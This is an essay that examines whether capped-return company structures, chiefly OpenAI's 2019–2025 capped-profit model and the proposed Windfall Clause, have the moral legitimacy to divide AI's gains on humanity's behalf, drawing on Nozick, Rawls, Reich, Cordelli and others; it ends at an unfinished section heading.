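# Moral legitimacy of capped-return structures for distributing AI value

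## How a capped-return company divides its money, and what legitimacy means

In a capped-return structure, each investor in a company can earn only up to a fixed limit, and whatever the company pays out beyond those limits goes to a nonprofit that controls it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted this structure in March 2019 and called it "capped-profit". OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Building such systems required more money than donors would give, so OpenAI adopted the cap to let investors make large profits, within limits, while the public received the rest through the nonprofit.

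OpenAI no longer has a cap. According to its *Our structure*, a change announced on October 28, 2025 gave all the company's owners, including the nonprofit, ordinary stock that grows in value with the business. The nonprofit still controls the company, and it held 26% of the stock when the change took effect. OpenAI's six years with a cap can therefore serve as a completed test case.

No electorate, legislature or international body asked OpenAI to hold a share of AI's gains for humanity, or told it how large the share should be. A small number of directors, founders and investors decided that by contract. They may have decided well, but whether they had the standing to decide at all is a separate moral question, which philosophers call a question of legitimacy. It is easier to discuss once it is clear how the money is divided.

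### The structure OpenAI announced in 2019

OpenAI (2019) wrote in the post *OpenAI LP* that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. It therefore created a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns without running it. The nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners.

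Each partner signed an agreement with two main terms. The first was that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of the organization's principles, would always come before the partners' financial interests, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. The second was a cap on returns, which OpenAI negotiated in advance with each partner and which was 100 times the money invested for the first round. TechCrunch noted at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

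Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected this to be by far the larger part, since success would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. To limit conflicts of interest, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees.

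The company's legal form changed over the years, but its basic design stayed the same. The legal scholar Gad Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that by August 2024 the business was a limited liability company named OpenAI Global, which the nonprofit controlled through intermediate entities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the same division of money to the US Congress in May 2023. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposing the company's later restructuring plans, quotes his testimony that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that the nonprofit kept all residual value "for the benefit of humanity".

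OpenAI gave the cap two purposes. In its 2019 post, it stressed spreading value. It wanted most of what it created, "monetary or otherwise", to benefit everyone, and it called the cap an important first step. Altman described the underlying worry in 2020, in a remark that the open letter also quotes. He said a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and he thought it clearly wrong for one group of investors to have that.

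The cap's other purpose was to weaken the profit motive. The 2019 post says that the design puts the mission ahead of investor returns. OpenAI was more explicit in a February 2023 post about preparing for AGI, where it explained that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and so to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It added sharing the benefits with society as a second reason, in parentheses.

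A policy can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A heavy tax on payouts would spread the money around but leave investors in charge. If the surplus above a cap were simply destroyed, the cap would still weaken the profit motive, but nothing would be shared. OpenAI's version could work only if the cap was low enough to limit investors' returns in practice and the recipient of the surplus used it for everyone.

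### The payout formula

The division of money fits in one line:

excess = max(0, V − (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ))

V is the distributable value, all the money the company ever pays out to those with a claim on it. Each C is one partner's cap in dollars, which for an investor is the sum invested times the agreed multiple. Employees with capped stakes count as partners too. If the caps add up to more than V, the nonprofit gets zero.

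A hypothetical company has two rounds of investors and, for simplicity, no employee stakes. The early investors put in $100 million, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, so they can receive at most $10 billion. The later investors put in $1 billion with a cap of 20 times, so they can receive at most $20 billion. The caps total $30 billion.

| Distributable value | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
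| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $60 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | 70% |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $970 billion | 97% |

At $20 billion the investors have made about 18 times their money and the nonprofit has nothing, but at $1 trillion the nonprofit has nearly everything. So a promise that "most" of the money will go to the public holds, in this example, only above $60 billion. Someone who thinks AGI will produce trillions will find the structure extremely generous, while someone who expects a large but ordinary technology company will see a normal investment with an unusual clause that may never apply.

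In the same example, the caps weaken the profit motive only when investors come close to reaching them. Below $30 billion, every extra dollar goes to an investor, who has as much reason to push for it as in any other startup. Weiss also argues that large technology companies that invest in AI startups often want early access to the technology or new markets for their own products, and a limit on financial returns doesn't affect those motives. Some investors, Weiss adds, can also profit through commercial deals between the startup and businesses connected to them. And because owners with a capped upside have less to gain from risk, Weiss expects them to resist giving up value today for uncertain gains later, including gains that might come from stricter safety standards.

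These seem like good objections to the cap as a safety device. They are weaker objections to it as a way of sharing money, because a cap that changed nobody's behavior would still send $970 billion out of $1 trillion to the nonprofit. The exception is the objection about side deals, since money that leaves through a commercial contract never becomes part of V.

Caps can also give the nonprofit a financial reason to take risks that investors would reject. Suppose the invented company can choose between a certain $30 billion and an even chance of $60 billion or nothing, which has the same average outcome. Investors would choose the certain sum, which pays their caps in full. The nonprofit would get nothing from that choice, but $15 billion on average from the gamble, so a board that cared only about the nonprofit's income would gamble. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, not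 to income, and might well have refused such a bet. Still, above the caps, the structure shifts the money motive from investors to the nonprofit that controls the company, rather than removing it.

### Where the formula simplifies

The example pays investors first and the nonprofit last. OpenAI never published its full payment order, but the parts that have come out suggest a more complicated arrangement. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites reporting that Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner, had rights as of March 2024 to up to 75% of profits until it recouped its investment. Such a term determines how early profits are split, with at least a quarter going to others, but does not by itself show how much Microsoft could collect in total.

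The nonprofit may also have had a small claim below the caps. A November 2025 update from Not for Private Gain puts the nonprofit's earlier stake at about 2% of the equity, based on reporting from 2023, plus the right to all profits above the caps. If that meant 2% of every payout, the nonprofit in the example would collect $400 million out of $20 billion instead of nothing, a substantial sum that barely changes the basic arrangement.

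V itself is a bigger complication, because it could stay near zero for many years while the price of OpenAI's shares climbed. Aestas, LLC (2023), the governing agreement of a company through which people held interests in OpenAI, opens with a warning that the company may never make a profit, and that OpenAI may put any or all of its cash flow back into research without obligation to the members. The nonprofit receives nothing from a high valuation until the company distributes profits or somebody buys the claim. V also excludes benefits that never pass through the company's accounts, such as a cheap and useful product or a medical discovery. OpenAI's talk of value "monetary or otherwise" included those benefits, but the cap did not cover them.

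### What legitimacy means

In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) pose the general question: why is anyone allowed to tell anyone else what to do? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense of legitimacy, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, from a normative one. For Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in it. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that a power may fail to meet however many people believe in it. The dispute over capped returns is about the normative sense, meaning the moral standing to make and carry out decisions for others. A poll showing that the public trusts OpenAI would be evidence of legitimacy in Weber's sense, but it would not settle whether the company has that moral standing.

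Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is legal, just or good. For example, twenty households share a garden. While the others are away, one resident hires a landscaper to redesign the whole garden and pays the bill alone. The deeds allow any household to alter the planting, so the work is legal. Every household ends up with an equal plot, so the division is just. The garden is much nicer, so the result is good. The neighbors can still ask who put this person in charge.

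On most accounts, a poor decision can also be legitimate. Suppose that all twenty households meet and vote for an ugly plan that unjustly gives the sunny plots to the loudest families and includes a shed that breaks the city's building code. The decision can still be legitimate, because the households had the standing to decide about their own garden.

Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy can be separated from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and unjust, but a just one is always legitimate. Philip Pettit disagrees with the last part because he thinks a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is illegitimate. Applied to companies, Rawls's view would in principle let a defender of OpenAI's cap establish its legitimacy by showing that the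 arrangement was fully just. On Pettit's view, the defender would still have to explain how OpenAI came to be the one imposing it. Legitimacy may also depend partly on good results. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that respect for the citizens' will is only part of what makes a political decision legitimate, and raises the case of an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change.

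All these theories were developed for the state, which can force people to obey. OpenAI forces nobody to accept a share of its profits, so a skeptic could fairly argue that a gift may need no license, and that asking whether it is legitimate may be a category mistake. If the resident in the garden example had owned the land, the neighbors would have had no complaint about a free new garden, except perhaps about its taste. Much of the disagreement over capped returns is about whether the gains from AI are more like a private garden or a shared one.

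### Three decisions, and three views of who may make them

A capped-return company involves at least three decisions, and each may need its own justification, so the question of whether "the structure" is legitimate is too broad.

The cap determines how much private parties can take before the nonprofit receives anything. If the later investors in the invented company had negotiated a cap of 50x instead of 20x, the caps would total $60 billion, and the nonprofit would get $40 billion out of $100 billion instead of $70 billion. That one contract term would shift $30 billion from the nonprofit to the investors, and the intended beneficiaries took no part in negotiating it.

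Changing the cap later raises a different problem because the nonprofit already holds a claim on humanity's behalf, and a higher cap gives part of that claim away. OpenAI left room for this from the start. In the 2019 post, it said it might update its implementation "as the world changes" but committed itself to the mission however the world changed. The partners to a contract can normally rewrite it if they all agree, but it is much less obvious that their agreement is enough when the change harms a third party, in this case all of humanity.

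OpenAI announced who would own the excess but gave no rule for spending it. TechCrunch reported that the nonprofit would hand out the money "as it sees fit". In its 2023 post, OpenAI mentioned one possible use, a very large experiment with universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone). The nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019, three of them OpenAI employees. In the trillion-dollar row of the table, a board of that size would decide how to use $970 billion.

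A justification for one decision doesn't necessarily justify the others. An investor's signed agreement plainly justifies limiting that investor's return, but it is irrelevant to whether the nonprofit should fund clinics or cash payments.

There are three competing views of where a warrant could come from. On the consent view, the agreement of those who put in money and work is enough, because they give up only what is theirs and impose nothing on anyone else. On the democratic view, whoever divides or spends wealth in humanity's name needs the approval of the people concerned, either directly or through institutions that answer to them. On the trustee view, a nonprofit board can rightly act for people who never chose it, as long as it is loyal to them, takes care and accounts for its actions. OpenAI took roughly this position when it wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty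 is to humanity".

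## The case that consent and voluntary giving are enough

On the consent view, a capped-return company doesn't need public approval, just as a person doesn't need it to give half her salary to charity. OpenAI's investors and employees accepted their caps voluntarily. According to OpenAI, the first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Investors like these can understand a contract and decline it if they dislike the terms.

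People outside the deal also seem to have lost nothing. When the hypothetical company pays out $100 billion, its nonprofit gets $70 billion. An ordinary company would have paid that money to shareholders, and the public would have received only the usual taxes. On this view, the arrangement doesn't need public authorization, because the people who gave something up agreed to do so and everyone else received a gift.

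### Nozick's theory of who may give what away

The argument assumes that the money belonged to the investors and the company in the first place. The best-known defense of that assumption is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought people are entitled to something if they acquired it when nobody owned it, received it from a rightful owner who freely handed it over, or got it as a remedy for an earlier injustice. If every holding arose in one of these ways, he considered the distribution just, however unequal.

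Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain starts with whatever distribution of income the reader considers just. A million fans then pay 25 cents each to watch Chamberlain play, which makes him $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to spend them this way. Nozick asks how a third party with no earlier claim on the money could gain one only because it changed hands.

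In this argument, OpenAI's investors take the place of the fans. They were entitled to their capital, and they invested it on terms that sent everything above the cap to a nonprofit. Nozick holds that owning something means having the right to choose what happens to it. If he is right, investors need no more permission to promise future returns to a nonprofit than to keep them.

John Rawls replied to Nozick that people acquire their holdings under known rules, which include taxes. On his view, Chamberlain was never entitled to the whole $250,000, because he earned it in a society that had already announced it would tax some of it. This is a serious objection to Nozick's views on taxation, but it does little to weaken the case for capped returns. It shows that a legislature may tax the money before investors get it, but not that investors need permission to give away what they have left. A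 defender of the consent view can therefore reject most of Nozick's politics and keep the modest claim that people may give away what is theirs after tax.

Even so, Nozick's theory fits some of OpenAI's decisions better than others. It fits the original cap well, because investors limited their own returns. But it gives them no right to raise the cap later by agreeing among themselves, just as the fans have no right to take their quarters back. They need the nonprofit's consent, which only its directors can give. The theory also lets a rightful owner use its property as it likes, so a small board could spend the whole excess on anything its charter allows, a consistent position that far fewer people will find attractive.

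### The law that already allows it

The consent view also has an answer, independent of Nozick, for people who want democratic authorization. Elected legislatures wrote the company law that lets partners divide profits by agreement and the charity law that lets a nonprofit own a business and spend the income on a public purpose. People can act within these general rules without a legislative vote on each arrangement, just as they do when they write wills or marry. On this argument, OpenAI's structure had democratic authorization from the day the partners signed, and a public that dislikes the result can change the law.

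Some of the closest legal work on this point concerns the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extreme future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) examined whether directors, who must act in their company's best interests, could lawfully sign it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe said that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea for some time but had done little with it because of this legal uncertainty.

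The analysis focuses on Delaware, the legal home of many major American corporations. Delaware law allows every corporation to donate for the public welfare. Courts usually defer to directors on whether a gift helps the company, but they require gifts to be reasonable in size. In the only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on the size of gifts, a court approved a donation to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

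A pledge to give away hundreds of billions of dollars is on another scale. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should value the pledge on the day of signing, when the chance of ever having to pay is tiny. They compare it to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant was probably reasonable pay at the time, even though it looks absurd in hindsight.

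This is a decent argument that such pledges are legal, but a weaker one that the public has authorized them. A legislature can allow reasonable corporate gifts without having considered whether a private board should hold trillions of dollars for humanity. Nozick, whose views otherwise support this side, dismissed the idea that citizens have silently agreed to be governed, joking that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". If silence doesn't count as consent to a government, it is hard to see why a legislature's silence about AGI should count as approval of OpenAI's structure.

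Another problem is which public gave its authorization. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the United States has only about 4.2% of the world's population. He uses the figure to argue against a nationalized American AGI project and for ordinary companies whose shares people around the world can buy. He also favors such companies because established property law may prove more reliable than a scheme invented for AGI.

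Bostrom backs this up with a rough comparison of Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and a project in which all Americans held equal stakes and foreigners held none at 0.96. The comparison supports the consent view against the assumption that control by one democratic government would be fairer to the world. But the 4.2% figure weakens the claim that American company law can supply humanity's approval.

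A defender could answer that other countries can still regulate AI products sold on their territory, and that accepting money from a nonprofit doesn't oblige them to stop. That seems right, although it shows only that they remain free to object, which is less than having agreed.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

The Windfall Clause would extend voluntary sharing from one company to a whole industry. A company that signed it would owe money according to its annual profit before tax, measured as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the pledge to world output because a profit that looks extreme today might look modest in a much larger economy. They offer these rates as an illustration:

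| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit within this band that the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profit.

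These thresholds are very high. When the report appeared, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with enough profit to owe anything. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band, where their definition of a windfall begins.

They give several reasons why a company might still sign. It could win goodwill from customers and more easily hire researchers who care about the social effects of their work. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to regulate the company harshly or seize its assets. All these benefits could start at signing, while the company might never have to pay.

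To estimate the cost, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the pledge costs about $649 million when the company signs. That is around 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The result depends heavily on the 1%. A 10% chance raises the cost to about $6.5 billion, and the possibility of an earlier windfall would raise it further. They therefore call the project time-sensitive, since a company that can see a windfall coming has much less reason to sign.

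A cap and the Windfall Clause can raise very different amounts. The cap limits what each investor can receive over the life of an investment, while the Clause takes part of the company's annual profit and sets no limit on any investor. Suppose again that world output is $268 trillion, and the hypothetical company with $30 billion of caps pays out $100 billion over its lifetime. The cap gives the nonprofit $70 billion. The Clause would raise nothing unless the company made more than $268 billion in profit in a single year. If the company made $5 trillion in one year and paid it all out, the Clause would raise $488 billion and the cap would raise $4.97 trillion.

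The Clause raises more than a cap when the cap is very large. If investors had put in $100 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, they could collect $10 trillion before the nonprofit received any excess. In the $5 trillion year, the cap would raise nothing, while the Clause would raise $488 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention OpenAI's cap as a possible variant of their own proposal. They think a cap deals more directly with the danger of a few shareholders becoming enormously rich, but could leave a class of shareholders who can never receive another dividend. Their own rates never take more than half of each extra dollar of profit, so the owners always gain when profits rise.

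An earlier, shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also called *The Windfall Clause*, gives a practical argument for the pledge, that it is easier to achieve than major tax reform because supporters only have to convince individual companies, not political majorities. A critic would object to the pledge precisely because it doesn't need majority support.

O'Keefe and colleagues take that criticism seriously in their 2020 report, which OpenAI helped to fund. They designed the best-developed voluntary scheme, but they don't think a company's agreement is enough. Since the money is meant for everyone, they think everyone should have some voice in how it helps them. They suggest that the public might elect some of the people who spend it, or that individuals could have the right to challenge its management in court. They also accept that sharing arranged by democratic institutions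 is often more legitimate than private sharing.

One reason offered for signing the pledge also causes trouble for the consent view. People who hope to benefit from the pledge may press governments to leave the company alone. The company would then be giving away its own money and also buying some protection from the legislatures whose general laws were supposed to authorize the gift.

Their report includes a historical example of this. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare in the colony. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company and the governor were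 both free to choose, but the Congolese people who would have benefited had no part in the decision.

### People who never signed

Consent binds only the people who give it, and AI affects many others. It may put them out of work, concentrate power in a few companies or, in the worst case, kill them. Investors' consent can't make these harms acceptable to the people who suffer them.

A defender of the consent view can answer that building AI and sharing the proceeds are separate activities. If AI is dangerous, governments should regulate the companies that build it, whether or not they cap returns. Removing the cap would leave the danger in place and give the public less money. This reply has merit, but it is hard to apply to OpenAI, whose capped structure existed to pay for building AGI and so tied the sharing to the risk.

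In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She will bear her share of the risk if someone builds machines far more intelligent than people, so they argue that fairness requires her to receive a corresponding share of the benefits if things go well. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* found it hard to accept a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who the commenter thought had made a global catastrophe more likely.

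Nozick's own account of risk also gives the girl a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in one chapter he allows people to do things to others without consent if they compensate them fully. The right price is what the two sides would have agreed to in advance, including a share of the gains. But people should ask first when feasible, and no payment can make up for injuries such as death.

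This may be the best reply available to defenders of the consent view. OpenAI could hardly have negotiated with eight billion people, so it arranged to compensate them through the nonprofit. But if the excess is compensation, it is a debt rather than a gift, and the company can't set its size by bargaining with its own investors. It would also be strange compensation, because the people the company endangered would get nothing until its investors had reached their caps.

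The reply has another weakness. Later in the same book, in the chapter with the Chamberlain example, Nozick returns to a stricter view of rights, on which compensation doesn't excuse acting without consent. Anyone who uses that chapter to defend the investors' property rights will find it hard not to be equally strict about the girl's right not to be endangered.

Defenders can still argue that the debt is smaller than it looks. New technology often helps people who never pay the inventor, and someone saved by a medicine that AI discovered has benefited even if the nonprofit never sends them money. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the harms they risk, while ignoring the benefits they bring to others, could create worse incentives than counting neither. Counting those benefits could greatly reduce what a company owes, but it doesn't entitle the company to set the amount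 alone.

### Whether the public had a prior claim

Nozick's question about Chamberlain concerned third parties who had no prior claim on the money. Critics of the consent view say the public did have a prior claim on AI's profits, because it helped pay for the research and produced the data. Nozick's theory offers limited help in settling this because he never spelled out what makes a first acquisition just, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious gap.

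O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the public heavily subsidizes AI by paying for basic research, engineers' education and much of the necessary infrastructure, and they think it appropriate for the public to recoup some of that investment. Defenders of voluntary giving can reply that governments funded this research for anyone to use, and that a university doesn't own part of its graduates' salaries. Governments that want a share of the profits can also ask for one in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that some American local governments do this when they subsidize sports arenas, using contract terms that benefit the public if the owners later sell the team for a windfall. Where a government attached no such terms to its support for AI research, a defender can say that it chose to give that support without claiming a return.

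The claim based on training data is harder to answer. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) observes that generative AI draws economic value from data that people produced through centuries of effort, and it presents profit-sharing as a way to compensate that work. A defender of voluntary giving could reply that copying a book doesn't take it away from anyone. They could add that a company that wrongly used someone's writing owes that writer a payment, but that this doesn't justify giving humanity a say over the company's profits.

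Nozick allowed people to take things from a common stock only if others did not end up worse off overall, a condition known as the Lockean proviso after the philosopher John Locke. He set the baseline low, at roughly how well people would have lived if nobody could own natural resources, and he thought free markets easily met the condition. If AI made goods cheaper, training on people's data would probably meet it for most of them. It might not for an illustrator who lost her living to a model trained on drawings that included her own. She would then be owed compensation, though the company could keep what it had built. Some philosophers would require more than Nozick did, and Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, points readers to a more demanding proviso by Wendt.

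If companies took some of the data unjustly, nobody could trace how much each sentence or picture contributed to their profits. Nozick faced a similar problem with old injustices. He suggested that rough payments to whole groups might be necessary, funded by taxes on the groups that had probably gained. Someone who accepts his theory could therefore support a very broad distribution of AI profits, but as a remedy owed to people rather than a favor from investors.

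The claim based on risk seems the strongest of the three prior claims, because it doesn't depend on any theory about who owns knowledge. The funding claim seems the weakest against any particular company, since its competitors used the same public research.

Defenders can accept all three and still say that taxation is the right way to collect what the public is owed. Neither a cap nor the Windfall Clause prevents a government from taxing AI companies. Investors would then be giving away part of what remained, so the argument returns to the modest claim that people may give away their own money after tax. This is a strong answer within one country, but as O'Keefe and colleagues note, national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. The girl in Azerbaijan bears the same risk as an American and would benefit very little from an American tax.

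## The case that sharing in humanity's name needs democratic authorization

Supporters of democratic authorization can agree that people may give away their own money after tax. They deny that this describes what a capped-return company does. A company that expects to capture a large part of the world's wealth, and settles in advance how much of it everyone else will get, has in their view taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Their argument has three premises:

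1. Deciding how to divide a large part of society's wealth is a public function.
2. Whoever performs a public function needs authorization from the people in whose name they perform it.
3. A cap that a company agrees with its investors has no such authorization.

If all three claims are true, OpenAI had no standing to divide AI's gains on humanity's behalf, however generous the division. That wouldn't mean OpenAI should have let investors keep everything.

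Premise 3 is the least controversial because the main objection to it, that general company and charity law already supplied the public's approval, is weak. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

### Reich on large foundations as a form of power

Premise 1 depends on scale. Nobody thinks that a bakery's owners perform a public function when they split the profits. But the hypothetical company's nonprofit could receive $970 billion. That is more than the roughly $410 billion Americans gave to charity in 2017, and more than the little over $800 billion that the country's nearly 100,000 private foundations together held in 2014.

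Those figures come from the political theorist Rob Reich, who wrote *Just Giving* (2018) and summarized part of it in an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Reich argues that large-scale giving is an exercise of power, because it directs private assets toward public purposes, and he thinks those who wield it are accountable to almost nobody. Companies fail if people don't want their products and politicians lose office if voters dislike them, but a foundation sells nothing and faces no election. The people best placed to criticize it are usually hoping for a grant.

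OpenAI differs a little from Reich's foundations because it has customers. They can cancel their subscriptions, which would shrink the excess, but they cannot influence how the nonprofit spends it.

Reich adds that taxpayers help to pay for this power. By his figures, a rich American who gave $1,000 to a food bank in 2017 bore $610 of the cost after the tax deduction, while a donor on the median income bore $850. This argument fits a capped-return company less well, because investors never own the excess and so get no deduction for it, although the nonprofit has the tax advantages of a charity. But Reich thinks the very rich would have too much power even without a tax break, and that point applies to a nonprofit with $970 billion whatever its tax status.

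American law once came close to adopting premise 2. According to Reich, creating a grant-making foundation required approval from a democratic body for most of the 19th century. John D. Rockefeller drew widespread criticism when he asked Congress to charter his foundation. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, told a Senate committee in 1916 that the foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations". Donors no longer need this approval. The history shows that a country can require it, though not that it should.

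Gunther (2019) reports in *Rob Reich* that Reich thinks foundations can earn a place in a democracy because they are free to experiment over long periods and to fund public goods that the majority may not favor. This argument would support an experiment like the basic income one that OpenAI mentioned in 2023, since voters could study the results and copy or reject the idea. It gives much less support to a nonprofit that permanently controls hundreds of billions of dollars, because spending on that scale would be national policy rather than a trial of it.

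### Cordelli on why good intentions aren't enough

The most ambitious defense of premise 2 comes from Chiara Cordelli, a political theorist at the University of Chicago who wrote *The Privatized State* (2020). Her *When Philanthropy is Uncivil* (2021) gives a short version that starts from Kant's idea of freedom. To be free, people need secure rights and enough resources to pursue their own plans. If they have these only because someone else chooses to provide them, they depend on that person's will, and Cordelli counts this as a lack of freedom even when the person is kind.

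Cordelli argues that a democratic government can avoid the problem because citizens authorize it to judge and act in their name. Kant called this kind of judgment "omnilateral", meaning that it belongs to everyone together. A philanthropist's judgment is always unilateral because, even if better intentions improve the decision, it remains one private person's decision about what others will get. "Philanthropists may be effective," Cordelli writes, "but only a democratic government can be legitimate." She compares large-scale philanthropy to a benevolent colonial power, which may supply things its subjects badly need but still can't act in their name.

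If AI put many people out of work and OpenAI's nonprofit paid them a basic income, they would depend for their living on a board they couldn't vote out. This is almost exactly the situation that worries Cordelli. Her argument has less force if the nonprofit funds museums or astronomy, because nobody's basic freedom depends on them.

One of Cordelli's supporting points also fits OpenAI badly. She observes that people call officials corrupt when they use their office for private purposes, but don't say this of philanthropists, who may use their money as they please. The directors of a charity are somewhere in between, because they have a fiduciary duty to its stated purpose and would breach that duty by spending the excess on themselves. Cordelli could reply that the judgment is still unilateral because a few private people wrote the purpose and a few others interpret it, though supporters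 of trusteeship would dispute that.

Other critics reject premise 2 altogether. Volokh (2026) describes a view in the tradition of John Locke that either a public or a private body can in principle perform any function, and the only question is which would do it better. On this view, an arrangement isn't illegitimate just because a private body runs it. That is plausible for garbage collection, since a town loses nothing important when a contractor drives the trucks. But the town council still decides who gets the service and who pays. OpenAI and its partners made the equivalent decision themselves, and it is harder to believe that only competence matters for that kind of decision.

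### Saunders-Hastings on acting for people without asking them

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political scientist at Ohio State University, is concerned more with how giving changes the relationship between donors and everyone else than with which tasks belong to the state. In her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that decisions affecting the public often come to depend on the preferences and judgments of the rich. *Doing Good and Doing Well*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes her central claim that it is "presumptively objectionable" for the very rich to control outcomes of common concern. This supports premise 1, although a presumption allows exceptions.

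She develops the argument with Reich in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, it would be absurd, and Nozick mocked it by imagining that all of a woman's suitors got a vote on whom she married. Theorists therefore usually apply it only to political institutions, which then set the rules for private choices.

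Saunders-Hastings and Reich accept that this division of labor might work in a just world, where everybody would have a fair say over the rules and private donors could do as they liked within them. In the actual world, many people have no say over those rules, so some of the duty to include those people passes to the donors. This answers the claim that OpenAI needed only to follow American law, since the girl in Azerbaijan had no vote on that law.

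Saunders-Hastings and Reich's main example is a program against HIV/AIDS that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but maternal and child deaths had risen, and critics worried that the program's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care. The head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a partner of the foundation, accepted that there may have been a "distorting effect" but said the fund's job was those three diseases, not local health care. Critics also complained that the program had excluded Botswana's elected officials from its decisions. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation's work very probably does far more good than harm, but they object that the foundation alone decided which effects counted.

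Supporters of democratic authorization also argue that people who claim to act for others have a special reason to include them. A company that pursues its own profit doesn't claim to know what is good for anyone else. A donor who says a decision serves certain people, but gives them no influence over it, treats them as unable to judge their own interests. OpenAI said it acted for all of humanity, so this argument seems to apply to it as widely as to any organization.

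Saunders-Hastings and Reich think a gift can insult people even when they consent to it. They imagine wealthy parents who set up a trust for their adult children that pays out at 18, 30 and 45, with conditions on how the children live and spend. The parents don't owe the money, and the children are better off and freely accept it. But the arrangement still expresses distrust of the children as adults, and it keeps the parents in charge for decades. Saunders-Hastings and Reich call this paternalism, and the example suggests that a nonprofit can wrong people even when its money is purely a gift.

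Defenders of capped returns will find it perverse that OpenAI would face this criticism for offering to share its profits, while an ordinary company that kept all of its profits would escape it. Saunders-Hastings and Reich can answer that profit-seeking companies probably cause more harm overall and face other criticisms. They also allow donors wide discretion over whether and where to give, and their objection is to how donors give and who controls the money afterward. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to a small board deciding alone how to spend the returns above the cap, but only a weak objection to the cap itself.

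They also do not think paternalistic gifts should always be blocked. They say it would be outrageous for the US government to stop the Gates program when Botswana's elected officials had accepted it.

### Sharing AI's profits and sharing control over AI

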